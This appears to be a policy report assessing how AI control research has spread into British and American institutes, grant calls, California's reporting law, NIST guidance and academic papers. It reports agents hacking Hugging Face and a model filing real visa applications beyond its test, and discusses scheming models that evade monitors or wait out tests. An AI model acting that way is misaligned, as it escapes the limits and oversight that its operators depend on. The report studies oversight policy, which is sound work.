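| Statistics of rare failures | Jiang, University of Alberta | No: failures too rare for ordinary tests to find |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit | No: a design for a safer model |
| More predictable training | Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | No |
| Physics data for studying how AI learns | Kahn, University of Toronto | No |
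| A mathematical model of misalignment | Van Roy, Stanford | No: how training produces bad aims |
| Data on honest human preferences | Duchi, Van Roy and Johari, Stanford | No |
| Designing human-AI interactions | Smolin, Toulouse; Dworczak, Northwestern | No |

Kong's project closely matches one of the problems in the call's control section. Like the other three Canadian projects, it receives C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year. That is about a fifth of the fund's average. The Tübingen grant is larger, since it pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

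The Tübingen group connects its work to the call's question about control. The connection is indirect, because control researchers rely more on a red team's attacks than on a model's own behaviour in tests. But the work could help settle whether models recognise when they are being tested, on which the evidence conflicts.

Economists routinely assume that people will exploit any rule that lets them, so the premise of control should not seem strange to them, and the two projects that use game theory and mechanism design (the economics of rules and incentives) might be closer to control than they look. But Bergemann and Morris's group plans to study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and what happens when its designers make it forget things, and neither topic requires a hostile model.

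A search of the titles would give the wrong answer. "Control" appears in only one of them, Bergemann and Morris's. Kong's title says "alignment".

If the eleven projects were representative of all 60, the one clear case would imply about five control projects, or about 22 if the three partial cases are counted too. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the eleven are not a random sample. AISI chose three to show variety, and the Canadian projects are included because Canada's contribution had to go to Canadian researchers. The sample is better evidence of the kinds of institution that won funding. Ten of the eleven projects are at universities or research institutes, and the other is at LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, although expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals.

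University scientists may also have good reasons to choose other subjects. Control experiments need strong models and realistic copies of a company's systems, which AISI and the AI companies have but an economics department lacks. Economists, statisticians and physicists can more readily contribute theory. In their statements of support, two of the fund's advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise the search for provable guarantees, but control research has mostly produced measurements.

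A new fund of this size also tempts scientists to relabel their existing work, as chemists did when governments started paying for nanotechnology. Kahn's project on how AI systems learn from data could be described without mentioning alignment. AISI knowingly accepted some of this risk by welcoming people who "may have never considered this topic before". Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a sponsor from AISI, which could make a relabelled project relevant or only make it sound relevant. Relabelling is unlikely to have inflated the number of control projects, because the fund is called "alignment" and applicants would be tempted to use that word instead.

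### Smaller grants and private money

AISI names control more explicitly in a smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, which it launched in March 2025, the same month it announced plans for its control team. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The fund is worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Nobody has promised to split the money evenly among the priorities, but an even split would give control £1.25 million.

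Under the terms in UK AISI's *Grants*, each project can receive £50,000 to £200,000, and applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money. That condition is aimed at the problem of researchers relabelling existing work, but applicants can easily claim to meet it and AISI will struggle to check. Ministers used "control" more loosely. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, one goal is to "ensure oversight and control of these highly capable systems", which could be a promise of ordinary human oversight.

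AISI's first grant scheme funded work to protect services such as banking, healthcare and transport from AI failures and misuse, and had little to do with control. It gave up to £200,000 each to 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

Canada contributed C$1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organisation (Government of Canada, 2025). The four Canadian projects cost C$660,000 for the first year. The remaining money would be enough to extend only two of them for a second year.

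CIFAR also runs a national programme. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists its first ten grants of C$100,000. One, "Maintaining meaningful control" at McGill University, is about helping programmers understand and direct the AI tools that write code for them, so it concerns the convenience and safety of a cooperative tool. A project of Bengio's, which aims to produce a monitor for AI agents, is more relevant to control, although its title doesn't include the word.

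Private funders supported this research before governments did. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The Alignment Project, a government-led funding call, opened with £15 million (about $20 million), more than Open Philanthropy's estimated spending for that whole year.

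Companies and philanthropists also support the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million. One of them, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is funded to work on monitors that look for scheming by AI agents, which is control research outside a university. The other grants come from calls for proposals on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

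None of these totals separates control from other research, so they cannot show whether it gets more public or philanthropic money. The Alignment Project also complicates the comparison because it is partly privately funded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contribute to it, and its research might one day justify restrictions on their own models. These companies have a real interest in better safeguards, but also in findings that cheap ones are good enough. A grant from a purely public source, such as DARPA's programme for American universities, would avoid that conflict, but the programme had no projects running by August 2026.

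Timing may be the more important difference. A philanthropy that makes grants every year can keep a small group going while its subject is out of favour. AISI offered a large sum once, gave applicants six weeks to submit first applications, and then decided not to repeat the offer soon.

### Who counts as an outsider?

Academic work is better evidence that an idea has spread if its authors came to the idea on their own. One checkable rule is to call a paper independent if no author has worked for, trained with or taken money from the groups that originated the idea, mainly Redwood Research and its close collaborators and trainees. Papers usually list employers under the authors' names and funders in the acknowledgements. Training is harder to check because an author may mention a past mentoring programme only on a personal website.

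The rule is too generous to Kong's project. It would probably count a paper from the project as independent, because the money comes from Canada through a fund led by AISI and none of it comes from Redwood. But the project closely follows a list of problems that Shlegeris helped write. A careful reader would record separately that somebody outside the founding circle is doing the work and that the question came from inside it. AISI's own staff should not count as independent, since they have written control papers with Shlegeris.

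The mentoring programme SPAR includes "AI control" among the subject tags in *Research Projects*, its list of 137 projects for people starting in AI safety research. The tag appears on a project led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, which builds on research from Anthropic to detect signs of deception inside a model. The tag shows that somebody at the programme or the university recognises control as a subject, which is level 1 of uptake. The project aims to stop a model before it acts on harmful intent, which is closer to level 3.

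### Three papers and three uses of the word

Academics who write about "control" or "controllability" may be continuing Redwood's programme or may have taken the word from elsewhere. The quickest way to tell is to check what they want to control and whether it might resist.

Li, Feng and Sun, who wrote *Position* (2026), are from Singapore Management University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group. They define controllability as a system's ability "to yield to explicit runtime authority", meaning that people can stop, overrule, redirect or restrict an agent while it works. They argue that good training does not guarantee this, because a model can prefer safe behaviour in general and still carry on when someone orders it to stop. They name AI control as one of the two earlier ideas closest to their own.

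Like the ISO specification on controllability, the definition doesn't address Redwood's question of what happens when the system does not yield. However, Li and colleagues also want a separate layer of software between an agent and its tools, which would prevent the agent from acting directly and could work without its cooperation. Of the three papers, theirs is the closest to a continuation of Redwood's work, since they share Redwood's view that alignment is not enough and propose a safeguard outside the model. It would be a continuation if they also examined how well the layer would hold up against an agent trying to get past it.

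In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney cites several AI control papers but takes the word from engineering. Perrier proposes using engineers' equations to steer AI at ten levels, from electronic circuits up to society, and gives a small example that connects two of them. At the lower level, each step of training changes the model's weights:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

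The weights w after a step are the weights before it, minus an update u that the engineer chooses, plus random noise ξ. At the upper level, the model's behaviour gets a score:

yₜ = c · wₜ + vₜ

The score y, which might measure how offensive the model's answers are, is a weighted sum of the model's weights plus more random noise. The engineer has to choose updates that keep the score close to a target.

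The noise in both equations averages out to zero. That might describe a careless model, but a scheming model's errors would come when they did the most damage and disappear when anyone was measuring. The example therefore leaves out the premise of AI control, that a model may be scheming. Perrier's wider toolkit can allow for scheming, because it includes methods for worst-case disturbances and for games against an opponent. Perrier suggests using the game methods to study deception, which would mean working on Redwood's problem with different mathematics.

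Kanwal and Tran, of Stanford and Northwestern, use the word "control" in a different sense from AI control research. They treat alignment as a control problem in which the changing quantities are human preferences. People's preferences shift as they use AI systems, so a system that perfectly serves their current preferences may help to form different ones. This raises a serious question about persuasion and autonomy, but it is unrelated to whether a model can get past its safeguards.

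All three papers have university authors whose affiliations show no link to the originating groups. Judged by affiliation and vocabulary, the papers would count as three independent contributions to AI control, but judged by whether they share the premise, they would count as perhaps half of one.

### A count that others could repeat

Counting papers properly would show more about academic uptake than a list of grants, and it would not take long. The natural place to look is arXiv, the online archive where AI researchers usually post papers before or instead of formal publication. The count could go as follows:

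1. Search titles and abstracts from January 2024 to December 2026 for "AI control", "control protocol", "control evaluation" and "intentional subversion".
2. Read each abstract, and keep the paper only if it deals with a model that may be working against its safeguards.
3. Record where every author works, and whether a peer-reviewed conference or journal has accepted the paper.
4. Check acknowledgements and personal websites for links to the originating groups, with AISI funding in a column of its own.
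5. Have a second person repeat steps 2 and 4 without seeing the first person's answers, and publish the disagreements.

The papers by Perrier and by Li and colleagues show how the search would go wrong. It would find Perrier's *Out of Control*, whose abstract mentions "alignment/control protocols", but the second step would probably remove it. It would miss the paper by Li and colleagues, which discusses AI control by name only in the body. Adding "controllability" to the search would find that paper, but also many papers about power grids and robots.

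Other errors would bias the results in predictable ways. Redwood publishes much of its thinking as essays and forum posts, so a count limited to arXiv would understate the founders' share and make the field look more independent than it is. Failing to identify authors who had trained with the founders would have the same effect. If 40 of 100 control papers came only from universities, and 15 of those had such an author, the independent share would fall from 40% to 25% once those 15 were excluded. Including papers from late 2026 would make peer review look rarer than it is, because they have not had time to get through it.

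The count would also have to separate papers influenced by Redwood from those that reached the same idea independently. A university paper that assumes a hostile model and cites Redwood shows that the idea spread. One that makes the same assumption but cites only computer security research suggests that other people would have reached the idea without Redwood, which supports the idea itself more than it demonstrates Redwood's influence.

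### Posts, groups and critics

A settled field can train its own newcomers, and the grants help only a little with that. The Tübingen award creates five posts. CIFAR's ten Catalyst Grants pay for up to 20 postdoctoral researchers, but on subjects such as misinformation, privacy and automated chemistry laboratories. The Canadian funding lasts one or two years and the Tübingen funding two, while a doctorate usually takes at least three, so the grants suit people who already have a doctorate and can start at once. To take on a doctoral student in AI control, a professor would need to be fairly sure of finding more money, and perhaps examiners.

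A course or yearly workshop would be a stronger sign of academic uptake than another short grant, if it continued after the first organisers left. Universities keep teaching a subject partly out of habit, which helps a young field once it is on the timetable. Control research has made more progress in peer review. Mainstream reviewers accepted Redwood's founding paper within months of its appearance, but that does not show that anyone besides the founders had taken up the work.

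Criticism from outsiders is a healthier sign than praise, because it takes effort and earns the critic no grant from the people criticised. Perrier's main complaint is that safety researchers, including those who work on control, report what happened with particular models under particular conditions, so their results are hard to compare and may not apply to the next model. The complaint is fair, within limits. By heavily discounting test results, Redwood itself concedes that passing one test leaves a good deal of doubt.

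Perrier's remedy is harder to accept because a formal guarantee is only as reliable as the equations behind it, and nobody has accurate equations for a large language model. Perrier recognises this as the main objection and answers that engineers can include uncertainty in their calculations. That works well for a plane in gusty wind, where they can estimate the uncertainty from past records, but less well for a model's goals, where no such records exist.

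The two approaches could still be combined. Red-team results might supply the numbers for a formal argument, and researchers could use the argument to identify which of its assumptions most need testing. AISI has not solved the problem of estimating how often a real agent would get past a monitor, which is partly a statistical problem about rare events. Jiang's project in Alberta is meant to improve that kind of estimate. Its summary deals with failures such as jailbreaks, and a model that chooses when to misbehave would violate the usual statistical assumptions. Even so, the project may be more useful to control research than some projects with "control" in their titles.

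A field can also be judged by whether its results replicate, and AISI built ControlArena partly so that two groups could run the same experiment. The most informative replication would come from a university group that had no part in the original work and was willing to publish a failed replication. The group would need access to capable models and several months of a good researcher's time, and many journals would consider the result unoriginal. Public funders could reasonably pay for this work, since a company has little reason to finance a test that might show its safeguards do not work.

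## How much does each channel say about lasting influence?

The channels most clearly linked to control research are also the easiest to shut down. AISI's control team can name the researchers it learned from, but a minister could close it at the next budget. California's reporting law is the most durable channel and will be much harder to repeal, but nobody has shown that control researchers influenced it. University research could eventually be both durable and clearly linked to control research, but it is the slowest to produce evidence.

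### Three explanations for the same safeguards

The argument that control research caused this uptake rests on the early dates and on the field's unusual red-team test. By July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had a control team and the EU's drafters had put AI models on their list of hostile insiders. Companies have long paid red teams to break into their networks, but those teams usually play outsiders or dishonest employees, and seldom the company's own software. AISI credits "the growing field of AI control research" for the question of whether safeguards would hold against agents that try to evade detection.

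OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents also shows signs of the idea. According to miclchen in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the top alert level is for coherent scheming, which OpenAI has seen only in difficult artificial tests. A company that learned only from experience would have little reason to include a category for something its agents had never done in real use. But people worried about scheming long before Redwood wrote about control, so the category may come more from AI safety research in general than from Redwood's work.

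The rival explanation is that computer security had these ideas before coding agents became a concern. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem of confining an untrustworthy program so that it cannot leak the data it works on. Two years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which gives "every program and every user" only the access the job requires. In 2011, after an army analyst passed a huge store of secret files to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies that handle classified information to set up programmes against insider threats. Zero trust, the principle DARPA cites for its sandboxes, became popular in the 2010s.

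NIST, NSA and CISA list least privilege and zero trust among the established practices that their October guidance builds on. Nine of the ten clauses on technical controls cite earlier security guidance, eight of them NIST's cybersecurity framework. The tenth tells operators to give agents clear instructions about what they may and may not do. Even the clause on red-teaming control measures, the one most like control research, cites the same item in the framework as a later clause on running drills. A competent security team that had to host an unpredictable program with hacking skills might well have chosen the same measures.

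The replies to NIST's January consultation on AI agents also support this explanation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the seven most repeated concrete requests, which include least privilege, narrowly limited credentials, and monitoring that can undo an agent's actions. All seven would suit an agent hijacked by a stranger, and none requires suspecting the model itself. Apollo Research had a different emphasis in its *NIST RFI* (2026), warning of loss of control and urging NIST to speed up the science of scheming. NIST therefore received the idea, but it was not among the popular requests.

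The third explanation is that neither field mattered much, because the incidents of 2026 would have forced any government to act. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how quickly events unfolded in October. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been given a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The president's new task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. The three agencies published their guidance the next day. Johnson reports that by then, many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened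 over the summer.

Ten numbered practices from three agencies take time to write, however, so the meeting can explain at most when they were published. The work had started earlier. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for planning so that "if systems fail" critical services suffer as little as possible. That concern is about breakdowns, and it predates both the summer and any sign of interest in hostile models. Companies also contributed. Another talk at the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), includes a part on how members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, share information.

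These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Security engineering supplied nearly all the measures, and the incidents gave officials a reason to act quickly. Control research made a narrower contribution by raising the question of whether the measures would still work if the model were the attacker, and by developing a way to test this. The best evidence for that contribution is that the test is well established at AISI, which has written papers with Redwood, but scarce in bodies with no visible tie to the field. DARPA is a partial exception because it reached something like the control premise through zero trust, though its sandboxing challenge doesn't include the test.

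### What would be missing without control research?

Without control research, AISI would probably still attack safeguards, since its Red Team became known for breaking protections against human misuse, but it would be much less likely to attack the monitors that companies run on their own agents. CAISI, which control research has barely influenced, is only a rough comparison because the British and American governments also want different things from their institutes. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

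Without the field of AI control, the Alignment Project would have changed more than any other public programme. Its section on monitoring asks for ways to estimate how likely a "trusted" model is to scheme, and for monitors with deliberately narrow abilities, according to UK AISI. These requests required more than a passing knowledge of AI control, which Shlegeris's authorship explains. The fund would probably still have existed without the field, but paid for alignment alone. Judging by the sample of eleven grants, the winners might have been much the same.

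Reporting duties could easily have developed without Redwood. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (March 2025) listed AI systems that evade human control among possible threats to national security, alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons, and based its scheme on incident reporting in other security-critical industries. A legislator could have arrived at a duty to report runaway AI the same way, without reading any control research. California's clause on a model that deceives its developer to get past "controls or monitoring" is harder to explain this way. Its wording is close to that of control research, but the resemblance is the only evidence of a link so far.

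Technical standards would probably look much the same without AI control research. The phrase "misaligned objectives" in NIST's January notice could have come from any branch of AI safety, and most of the October guidance could have come from a security handbook.

It is becoming harder to separate the two fields. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the security field should do next, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Shlegeris is one of its twelve co-writers, alongside people from RAND, the security company Palo Alto Networks and Irregular, which tests AI models. One listed project is to study "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the computers that host it. It ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Experts outside the group that started AI control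 evidently see acting on its premise as a worthwhile precaution that needs few resources, which is roughly how Redwood first presented it.

Several of the paper's co-writers work for firms that could profit if others followed its recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Control research could lead a future security guideline to treat agents as attackers, but its influence would be hard to trace if the guideline cited only work like this paper.

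Better records would help, but some governments are reluctant to release them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November 2026 the administration declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary scheme for testing AI models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The documents might have shown whose proposals officials read. Staff movements are less useful as evidence, because Redwood's best-documented route into government has been co-written papers and one co-written grant call. Landry's survey also gives little reason to treat personal contact as evidence of use.

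### How each channel can fail

Grant programmes end unless someone renews them. When AISI backed away from a second round of the Alignment Project, the change attracted little attention because nobody had to defend a cancellation and existing projects kept their funding.

It takes a majority to undo a law, but lawmakers can weaken one before it takes effect, as New York's did when they removed the independent audit from the RAISE Act. Federal pre-emption would be a bigger threat, because one act of Congress could remove the duties in every state. A new law can also cover less than its supporters expected, as California's did in the case of the Hugging Face hack.

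A standard can fail without anyone withdrawing it if companies never apply it or its drafting stalls, as seems to be happening with NIST's overlays for agents. Research papers remain available whatever a government does, but short grants cannot pay researchers' salaries for long.

The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, classed efforts to make society more resilient as part of control. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives resilience its own chapter, and its chapter on control has two parts, one on monitoring and intervention and the other on "controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems". The revision kept the term "control" but narrowed its meaning, which is a modest sign that the subject is becoming better defined. However, the document only lists priorities and doesn't commit any government to funding them.

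### The American institute under three names

The American institute is the best test so far of what happens when a government changes its policy. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It also gives the centre six tasks.

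Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on commercial potential but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

The centre was renamed a second time in the autumn of 2026, after the president had told agencies to stop using "artificial intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The six tasks that NIST now lists are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The first renaming therefore came with a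 new mission and the second kept the old one, even though the second name suggests a larger change.

Even the centre's mission was a poor guide to its later work. Lutnick's list suggested that the centre would leave misaligned American models alone, but seven months later CAISI included them in its notice on agent security. In October 2026 it helped to write the federal government's closest approach to AI control. Technical work can evidently continue under a mission that doesn't mention it, provided some staff are interested and nobody senior objects. NIST's list of notices shows that joint work with AISI also continued.

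The centre's independence has held up less well. The administration fired one director in April 2026 within days of hiring him, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, though others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

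In June 2026 the administration also reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Publication did not stop entirely, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released later that month. But a public body that reports mainly on foreign models puts little pressure on US companies.

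The American institute never had a control team, so its history cannot show whether a government would protect one. It does suggest that if AISI fell out of favour, the office would probably survive, perhaps under another name, and some of its specialists would carry on. AISI would be more likely to lose its freedom to publish embarrassing results about domestic companies, which control testing needs more than most work does.

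A statute would make the American centre harder to abolish. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would not require the centre to study control unless Congress listed it among the centre's tasks, and the White House could still choose the director.

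### Rating the five channels

The table counts delay from December 2023, when Redwood's founding paper appeared.

| Channel | Highest level of uptake | Traceable link | Ease of reversal | Delay before the signal appeared | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute teams | 4 | Strong in Britain, none visible in the US | Easy | 15 months | Moderate |
| Grant calls | 4 | Strong for the Alignment Project, none visible for DARPA | Very easy | 19 months | Easy |
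| Reporting duties | 5 | Weak | Hard | 25 months | Duty hard to fake, compliance easy |
| Standards | 3, narrowly | Weak | Hard to withdraw, easy to ignore | 34 months for guidance, longer for a formal standard | Easy |
| Independent research | 3, with the beginnings of 4 | Moderate | Moderate | Still unclear after 36 months | Moderate |

Institute teams reach level 4 because AISI has attacked companies' monitors and told the companies which attacks got through. The British link is strong because AISI and Redwood staff have written papers together. Reversal is easy because closing a team takes only a budget decision. The signal came quickly because AISI's leaders could start hiring in March 2025 without asking a legislature. Faking rates as moderate because anyone can announce a team, but a series of specific findings about a named company's monitor is harder to fake.

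Grant calls also reach level 4, because AISI has committed money to research that includes control. Shlegeris helped write the call, which makes the link unusually clear. A fund ends unless someone renews it, so this is the easiest of the five channels to reverse. The call came out 19 months after the founding paper, but results from the projects will take a year or two more. Uptake is easy to fake here because applicants can relabel their existing work as control research, and a funder has little incentive to scrutinise its own programme.

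The reporting duties in California's law are at level 5 because the law sets who must report, the deadline, and the penalty. Their link to control research is weak because other industries already had incident reporting, although one clause sounds like control research. The duties are hard to reverse because that would take a vote in the state legislature or an act of Congress. They took effect in January 2026, after 25 months. Although a legislature cannot easily fake a fine, a company can comply by writing a vague framework and following it to the letter.

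Standards narrowly reach level 3 because of the October guidance, which is advice and not a formal standard. Its clauses come from NIST's own security documents, so its link to AI control ideas is weak. Standards bodies seldom withdraw a text soon after publishing it, but companies can ignore a voluntary one from the first day. The guidance took 34 months, and an international standard on control is still some way off. A company can easily claim to follow such a text because it needed most of the measures anyway.

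For independent research, level 3 reflects university work that treats the model as something that may resist. Kong's funded project in Alberta is the start of level 4. The link to Redwood can be only moderate, because a paper with very close ties to it would not count as independent. Ease of reversal is also moderate, because papers outlast a funding cut but research groups often do not. Nobody has yet counted the papers to see whether there is a trend. It is easy to relabel one paper as control research, but faking a careful replication takes nearly as much work as doing one.

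The most informative development would combine a strong link to control research with a durable form, such as a law. British MPs have asked for a legal power to get access to developers' models. AISI is the one public team whose use of control research is well documented. If Parliament gave it that power, it would no longer depend on companies' goodwill for access, and ministers would find it harder to let the team decline. Researchers would welcome a new grant call with "control" in its title, but it would be much weaker evidence of lasting influence.

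### Does it matter who gets the credit?

Some would call unattributed adoption the best possible result for control research. The sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "obliteration by incorporation" for ideas that become so familiar that nobody cites their source. Engineers apply least privilege every day without mentioning Saltzer and Schroeder. Redwood wanted safeguards that even a careless company would accept, and companies will more readily accept something that looks like ordinary security. If the idea is spreading this way, a search for traceable links will miss much of its success, and more each year.

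This is a fair criticism of the weak ratings in the table, which show only that nobody has found a good link. One may still exist. The criticism also rightly puts safeguards ahead of who gets credit for them, because a safeguard protects people equally well whoever thought of it.

When control ideas spread without credit, the control premise can be lost too. Suppose two companies both restrict their agents' network access and run a monitor, as the October guidance recommends. One checks its monitor against problems that employees have noticed, while the other also has a red team play the agent and try to get past it. Their safeguards look identical on paper. Miclchen reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. That is a good result, but it covers only misbehaviour that a person could see. Neither the employees nor the check would catch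 a model that hid its actions well. Verma similarly argues that nobody can contain or control what they can't see.

The loss may be small for the agents of 2026. Most of the known incidents involved models that pushed too hard to finish a task, and ordinary security measures, properly applied, would have stopped many of them. The missing protection would matter later, with models that can recognise a test and wait until it is over to misbehave. Until then, the two companies might have equally clean records, and an inspector who knew only the written standard would pass both.

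Government buyers could keep the premise of AI control without insisting on the label by writing it into contracts. Apollo Research has urged the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to include scheming and control evaluations in their agreements for prototype AI systems, with acceptable failure rates as a measure of success. Suppliers would then have to run the tests, whatever they called them. However, even AISI cannot yet estimate a failure rate from a red team's results. Until someone can, a buyer could use a cruder condition that requires people outside the company to spend a month trying to get past the monitor and report every attempt that worked.
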